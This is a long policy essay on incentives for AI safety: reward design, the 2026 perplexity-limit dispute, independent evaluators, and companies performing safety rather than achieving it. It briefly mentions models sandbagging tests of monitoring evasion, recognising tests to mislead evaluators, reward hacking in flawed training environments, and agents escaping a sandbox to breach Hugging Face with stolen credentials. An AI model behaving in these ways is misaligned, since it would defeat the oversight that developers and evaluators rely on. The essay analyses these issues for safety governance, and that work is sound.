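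The argument can be written as a simple formula. If the worker does not mind an uncertain income, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

*V*₁ − *kV*₂.

*V*₁ is the value of a unit of measured work and *V*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work. *k* is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work.

Suppose a funder can measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests but cannot measure progress in research on deception. A unit of work on refusals is worth $3 million to the public, and a unit of work on deception is worth $5 million. If each extra unit of work on refusals takes 0.4 units away from deception, the best reward is $1 million per unit, a third of what that unit is worth. If it takes away 0.6 units, the best reward is zero, and if it takes away more than 0.6, any reward does more harm than good.

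The argument only applies if the developer would do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, since a company that does no research on deception has none to give up. *k* also depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people. It is high if a company moves its deception researchers onto refusals, but could be close to zero if the company uses the reward to hire new staff. If both teams use the same new tools, rewarding one could even help the other. Nobody has measured *k* for AI safety work, so a funder should be cautious about attaching a very large premium to a narrow test.

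Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving easily measured tasks to some workers and the rest to others. A funder could pay companies for good test results and give grants to outside researchers for work that tests miss. These researchers would have no reason to abandon a difficult question to raise a company's score. But they would still need access to the company's models, and the company's own alignment team would still be under pressure to work on whatever earned the premium.

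### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about perplexity, a measure that concerns a model's capability, not its safety. No agreement had yet adopted it. OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models may become, so they need a way to tell when a model has reached a limit. A government that wanted to reward companies for respecting a limit would also need a way to tell.

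Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives it problems and rewards good answers. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

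On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. The essay also disclosed figures that OpenAI had kept private. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

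Perplexity has some advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post about the proposal, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. Because perplexity is a number, companies also have less room to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold than they would with a written case for safety.

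On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most importantly that it does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

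A limit on loss could stop the wrong model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports another of Kaplan's comparisons in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit would stop it first, even though it scores 137 on the index and o3 scores 149.

Kaplan also warned that companies could easily make their loss look worse without making their models any weaker. A company close to the limit wants a bad result, which reverses the usual problem with a safety score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

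Auditors would easily notice a missing letter. They might find it harder to judge a company that split text into fragments in an unusual way, or trained its model to predict several fragments at once. The company might have good technical reasons for either change. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

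Kaplan's remaining objection resembles Holmström and Milgrom's argument. If a limit on perplexity covers only pretraining, companies will put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and according to 凤凰网, it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a badly designed task may learn to do the same elsewhere. The limit could therefore slow capability gains while making alignment worse.

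Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, gives some evidence of how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to them, especially once reinforcement learning is one of the few ways left to improve a model.

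Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods during the limit without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a company then broke the agreement, or everyone agreed to relax it, progress could quickly return to near its original path. Thieves could steal the unused methods too. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

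Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these objections, because a flawed standard would still gain some time and companies could improve it later. That is reasonable for a temporary limit, but a large reward would need a better measure. It would give companies a stronger reason to exploit the flaws, and a company that hid its model's abilities would be rewarded for doing so.

Kaplan suggested tracking three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica also wants more attention to AI's share of the work of developing new models, and to whether monitoring is improving. These measures relate more directly to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they require more judgement than perplexity does. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its ability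 to evade monitoring.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code, so a loss of 0.76 does not mean the same thing at both. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data, which it would have to keep secret. Pachocki's essay does not say who would do this or who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit. The Rupture Brief reports that the essay OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November names no outside verifier either.

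## Who should do the checking, and who should pay for it?

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and an AI developer that had to prove its safety might do the same. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If the auditor reports a failure and the developer hires someone else, the auditor loses $1 million. As with false tax claims, if people rarely found out when an auditor wrongly passed a developer, the penalty would have to be much larger than that to deter it. A lenient auditor may also get more work, because other companies will want to hire it.

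*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

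Duflo and colleagues tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system already barred an audit firm from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

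The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities and lasted two years. About half kept the existing system. The researchers made four changes for the rest:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
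4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some factories under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors.

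About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. If the system were permanent, factories and auditors might find ways around it that they did not find in two years.

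### Would the same changes work for AI?

An AI evaluator who depends on a developer for work has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, even if the evaluator cares about safety. The back-checks are harder to copy in AI, because an engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit.

Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a saved copy of a model does not change between visits. A second evaluator could rerun a test of how the model responds to dangerous requests and catch a first evaluator who had invented the results. But repeating a test does not show whether it covered the right danger, and a model that recognises the test could give both evaluators misleading results.

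Evaluators can also disagree about what the evidence means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data. In a separate assessment, it said that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A back-check cannot settle such a disagreement, because nobody has a correct interpretation to compare with the evaluator's.

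Funders could also test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A funder could similarly train a model to deceive its users in certain situations, give it to evaluators alongside ordinary models, and see which ones report the deception. This would test both skill and honesty, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

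Back-checks would also have to be more frequent than they were in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified reports on ten factories, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, had an 89% chance of at least one visit. At the same rate, an evaluator who writes one report a year on one AI company would have only a 20% chance of being checked that year. With so few leading developers, a funder could afford to recheck every report.

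The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An honest report on an AI company will not have a similar effect unless the company loses something when the report is unfavorable.

### Who checks AI companies now?

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that go further by putting evaluators inside the companies.

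In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

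In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which both study how models work internally). The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment.

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
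| Auditors in the Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Pollution and equipment at the factory | A report to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal tools and unpublished data | Its own conclusions, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR's donors, for METR's part | What each agreement covers | Their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential details and request delays |
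| Government institutes | Governments | Taxpayers | Usually what the company agrees to show | Their own reports, without confidential details |

METR's funding is close to the pay arrangement in the Gujarat experiment. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a fee from Anthropic.

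METR still needs Anthropic's permission to check the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

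Gyges is right that the access can be revoked, but draws too strong a conclusion from it. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, involving someone from the research group Redwood Research, also found new ones. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold, although both thought the danger in that case was low. How Anthropic would react to a finding that delayed a valuable product is still unknown.

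METR obtained a useful right to say publicly whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depend on the redacted material. That is how readers know about the redactions in METR's October assessment. OpenAI's right to request delays in publication could matter as much as redaction, since the company might have replaced a model by the time a critical report on it appeared.

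Government institutes do not need a company's fees or a donor's approval, although Britain's runs a grant fund that OpenAI helps to pay for. But the British and American institutes have relied largely on voluntary cooperation, so a company that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next. The European AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to the most capable models. Governments also have their own interests. A defence ministry that wants fewer limits on a model, for example, is a poor judge of whether those limits are adequate.

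### Can employees talk to evaluators?

An evaluator with access to thousands of internal documents still needs employees to explain which ones matter. METR's October assessment took eleven weeks, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Employees will be less helpful if they think they could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

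That fear became a public issue at OpenAI in October 2026. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they had been involved in the investigation.

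OpenAI and the researchers it fired give different reasons for the dismissals, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

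Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make the company safer. But the letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could be true even if all three had broken the rules. Colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same, so their safest choice is to tell evaluators less.

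A written agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty. It would list what employees may tell an evaluator and make the evaluator responsible for keeping that information confidential. If the company later accused an employee of saying too much, someone outside that employee's chain of command could review the case before any dismissal.

### How to make evaluators more independent

Assigning evaluators at random would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. A government or an independent body could draw each evaluator from a list of organisations qualified in the relevant field, since an expert on biological weapons may know little about deception. A company should be able to object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but not to reject names freely, or it could keep rejecting evaluators until it got a lenient one.

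Companies will object that every new evaluator is another place secrets could leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping the same evaluator for two or three years would mean fewer organisations learn a company's secrets, but it would also give the evaluator time to become friendly with the company's staff.

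Paying evaluators from a central pool would remove their dependence on particular clients. But if the pool took 2% of every reward, evaluators as a group would lose $700,000 by failing a company that stood to receive $35 million. Each applicant should instead pay a fixed, non-refundable fee before the evaluation starts. Donations like those METR receives also avoid dependence on clients, but they may not cover regular checks of the whole industry.

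An independent evaluator may still be careless or dishonest, and back-checks help address this. It is also fairer to base an evaluator's bonus on agreement with a careful second test than on the verdict, because paying extra for every failure would give the evaluator a reason to invent failures.

Making evaluators legally liable would discourage them from passing a company they knew to be dangerous. However, neither evaluators nor developers could pay for a catastrophe, and fear of ruin might lead good evaluators to leave the field or write reports too vague to be wrong. It would be more practical to fine an evaluator or withdraw its licence for skipping agreed tests or hiding results, even if no accident followed.

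None of these measures helps if the company conceals the most important evidence. Employees may be the only people who know that the company left out a test or ignored a warning, so those who report it need protection from retaliation, including the loss of any shares they have already earned.

### Too few evaluators and too much money

More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than it could use, but AI has too few. METR lists 27 technical staff, so a team of six would take more than a fifth of them. Putting six people in each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 54, twice METR's technical staff.

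The shortage also means that apparently separate checks may rely on the same people. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, has a contract to advise the European AI Office and receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. Using one evaluator makes companies easier to compare, but if its methods overlook a danger, the mistake affects every company it checks.

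A funder could start funding evaluator training and new evaluation groups several years before it offers a large reward. If the reward came first, companies would need certificates immediately, and the quickest way to meet the demand would be to license people who did not know how to test an advanced model.

A large reward also gives companies a reason to influence the evaluator. The auditor in the opening example made $200,000 a year from its client. A certificate that brought the client a $35 million tax credit would be worth 175 times as much, so the client could easily afford to reward leniency. It could do this without a bribe, by offering the evaluator a consulting contract or hiring the evaluator's staff at much higher salaries. American law already restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A reward scheme could do the same for AI evaluators,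 and require their staff to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed.

METR has not faced this pressure in its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company earns a tax credit or a contract by passing. The good record of these arrangements so far is therefore weak evidence of how evaluators would behave in a scheme with a lot of money at stake.

Funders can reduce the pressure on evaluators by avoiding a single pass mark. If a company receives $35 million for a score of 80 and nothing for 79, one generous judgement by the evaluator could be worth $35 million. If the company instead receives $1 million for each point between 60 and 95, a judgement that raises its score by one point is worth only $1 million.

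## Do companies perform safety instead of achieving it?

Even a strict, independent evaluator may approve a company that does everything a scheme asks without making its systems any safer. A company performs safety when it gets credit for a safety practice that reduces danger less than the credit implies, and it knows this or has avoided finding out.

A company that tries hard and fails meets the first two conditions but not the third. Outsiders can see the credit and sometimes measure the danger, but they rarely see the internal records that show what a company knew. The performance can also happen without anyone planning it, since communications staff may announce a commitment in good faith while the managers who set the budgets never read it.

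### Four ways to perform safety

One way companies perform safety is by relabelling other work as safety work, which includes presenting capability gains on a test as safety gains. Honest staff also misclassify work, but they should sometimes put real safety work under other headings too. A company is probably relabelling if nearly every mistake raises its safety total, or if the labels change just before a reward begins while the same people continue the same projects.

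Selective disclosure means publishing favourable evidence and withholding the rest. If a model is exactly as safe as its rivals, luck might put it above their average on five tests out of ten. A company that published only those five would appear consistently safer than its rivals. Companies can also have good reasons to withhold information, since details of their security would help a thief. A company that never publishes its biological tests may have a similar reason, but if it publishes them after a good result and stops after a bad one, it is probably protecting its reputation. A funder could ask for a list of planned tests in advance, then check that the company later gives a result for each one or a reason for withholding it.

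Organisational researchers use the term decoupling for when an organisation adopts a policy that does not change its decisions. For example, a developer might write a careful risk assessment of every model after its executives have fixed the release date. If it has released 20 models under its policy and delayed none, either all 20 were safe enough or the policy had no effect. Decisions in which safety and profit conflicted are better evidence. If the policy works, the company should sometimes delay a release or cancel a feature because of it, and should finish each assessment before making the decision it justifies. A company that breaks its policy by accident should have records of noticing the lapse and correcting it.

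Finally, a company may stop keeping a promise once it has earned the credit. OpenAI earned the credit for its superalignment promise when it announced it. But an honest company may also abandon a promise if it learns that keeping it would be useless or harmful. A company's explanation is more convincing if it discovered the problem after making the promise, and less convincing if it abandoned the promise just before keeping it became expensive.

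### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included looking for dangerous behaviour in their models, protecting the models' weights and researching AI's risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

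The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

A zero means Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it. Some of the companies build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

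Companies averaged only 34% on the commitment to bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for these low scores, because a bounty is useless if outsiders don't know about it. The scores are therefore better evidence that companies signed a promise and did not act on it, although they don't show whether the companies ever meant to.

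High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research in a period that included the closure of its superalignment team, because the indicator required only that a company do such research, not that it do as much as it had promised. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies would want customers to know that anyway.

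The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it did not score what they were doing before they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

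### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, so it should be easier to tell whether a company has followed its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

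They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had already written down for each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

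Part of the shortfall comes from scientific uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly which test result should stop a release. That excuse is weakest for the widest gap, which is in assigning responsibility. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or let its internal auditors check the process without a scientific breakthrough, but the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

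Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The frameworks were also particularly weak on preventing people from losing control of an AI system, the risk closest to alignment. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, without saying which protections they would use.

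These scores measure how easily a company could follow its framework without changing any decisions. They don't show whether its decisions changed, since a company can be more careful than a vague framework requires or ignore a precise one. To detect decoupling, an outsider would need to compare the framework with the company's records of delayed, restricted and approved releases.

### The commitments that companies weakened

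The review of July 2026 that accused companies of retreating from their promises was the AI Safety Index. According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. In deciding whether to proceed, it may now compare its models and safeguards with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.
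- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already pose. It must say so publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the others'. The framework still provides for halting development at its highest danger level.
- Google DeepMind had, in the reviewers' judgement, effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
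- Meta had also retreated from its pause commitments, according to the reviewers.

OpenAI published its revision in April 2025, and the other three companies published theirs between February and April 2026.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who were already very worried about advanced AI. Their views matter less for the claim of a retreat than for the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. But calling a revision a retreat still requires judging whether the company had a good reason for it.

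Besides competition from less careful developers, Anthropic cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost. In its announcement, Anthropic added that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require government help. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

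This was better than quietly making the old policy meaningless, because the public could see what the company had given up. But some of the reasons were not new. Anthropic says it knew when it wrote the policy in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would be coordinating them by the time they were needed. The new information was that governments had not done so and that the tests were more ambiguous than expected.

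The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic changed the policy after meeting the existing safeguard requirements, at what it called a reasonable cost, but before the more demanding ones applied. A company that intended to keep the promise only while it required little would do this, but so would one that discovered, while preparing for the next stage, that its plan would not work. The published documents do not show which explanation is right, though internal ones from 2023 might. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken.

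OpenAI's conditions suggest a related reason. Withholding a dangerous ability protects the public less if another company's model already gives it to criminals. But if every company uses this argument, one careless developer can lead the next to weaken its safeguards, which then justifies weaker safeguards elsewhere. Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the others does not stop this, because the others' safeguards can keep getting weaker.

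The reviewers' verdicts alone do not show whether new facts justified Google's and Meta's changes. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell this from sensible revision unless companies list and explain their changes. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for most new versions of its policy, but lists none for the February 2026 version that removed the pause.

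### Two environmental schemes with different results

Other industries have made voluntary promises for longer, and outsiders have compared some of those promises with measured results. The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

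In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that facilities had to report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

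Companies with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This second result is weak evidence that membership made firms worse, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. None of their tests showed that membership improved firms' performance.

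The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since joining, even though non-members were improving at least as fast. King and Lenox mention an innocent explanation for the members' slower progress: if members reported their emissions more carefully at the start, they would have looked dirtier than they were, and their later progress could look slow.

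ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management launched in 1996, seems to have done better. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared how many months 151 certified American facilities and more than 3,500 uncertified ones each spent in breach of air pollution law in 2000 and 2001.

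Facilities that get certified may differ from those that don't, so Potoski and Prakash first estimated how factors such as earlier violations, inspections and emissions affected a facility's chance of certification. After adjusting for this, they estimated that certification reduced the time spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Without the adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a gap of 1.1 points. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the adjustment being right.

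| | Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The industry's trade association | An international standards body |
| Who checked compliance | The company itself | An outside auditor, with a new audit every year |
| Penalty for failure | Expulsion, which the association never used | No formal sanctions beyond the need to be recertified |
| Estimated effect | No faster fall in emissions than at other firms | About 25 fewer days a year in breach of air pollution law |

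Potoski and Prakash suggest that the outside audit made the difference because it caught companies that adopted the standard on paper and then ignored it. They also think the management system helped companies that broke rules out of ignorance. But Responsible Care required management systems too, so the audit is the more likely reason for the different results. Certification was also a more expensive signal, costing between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and government regulators told the researchers that they took it seriously.

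The comparison is imperfect because one study measured emissions and the other measured legal compliance. In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list several studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, including one by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak. ISO 14001 also operated alongside inspectors who could punish companies for breaking the law, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would work without them.

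Certification seemed to help most at facilities with the most room to improve. The estimated benefit was slightly smaller among facilities with perfect compliance records, at 6.5 points instead of 7.7. This is a reason to open a scheme to companies with poor records, as long as outsiders check what they do after joining.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Management standards can fail because nobody checks the results, but companies can also cheat on official tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained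 the software.

Volkswagen built decoupling into its cars. They met the condition in the laboratory, but neither that nor the law's heavy penalties for cheating protected the people who breathed the exhaust. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting that it had cheated. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

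Volkswagen's software was strong evidence of intent because engineers had written it to detect emissions tests. A difference between an AI model's behaviour in tests and in real use is weaker evidence, since models can learn to recognise tests without being designed to. The developer's response to discovering the difference would reveal more. An honest company would investigate, warn the evaluator and stop advertising the score. A company that kept using the score would be performing safety from then on, even if the problem had begun by accident.

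### When a weak promise becomes real

Some researchers are more hopeful about promises that begin as public relations. King and Lenox describe three ways a voluntary code might change a company without formal penalties: other firms can embarrass a company that lags behind, its staff can come to believe in the code, and members can teach one another better methods. They found little evidence that these were enough for Responsible Care in its first seven years.

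The programme changed later, partly because outsiders published results like these. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It had also introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses the research, cites a federal report that credits the research with helping the programme improve. The critics could check the industry's claims because they had years of emissions data that companies were legally required to report. AI companies have no equivalent duty to report how often their models deceive people.

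Anthropic says its original policy also had real effects. To meet the policy's requirements on chemical and biological weapons, the company developed better filters for dangerous questions and answers, and it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. Anthropic might have built some of the filters anyway, but staff treated the policy as a condition for release, which probably made the filters a higher priority. These safeguards mostly address misuse, so they are weaker evidence that the policy increased alignment research.

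Voluntary frameworks have also shaped the law. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework the developer must publish. At its July 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The fine may still matter, because a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would be embarrassing. However, it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company has less to fear if its framework commits it to little.

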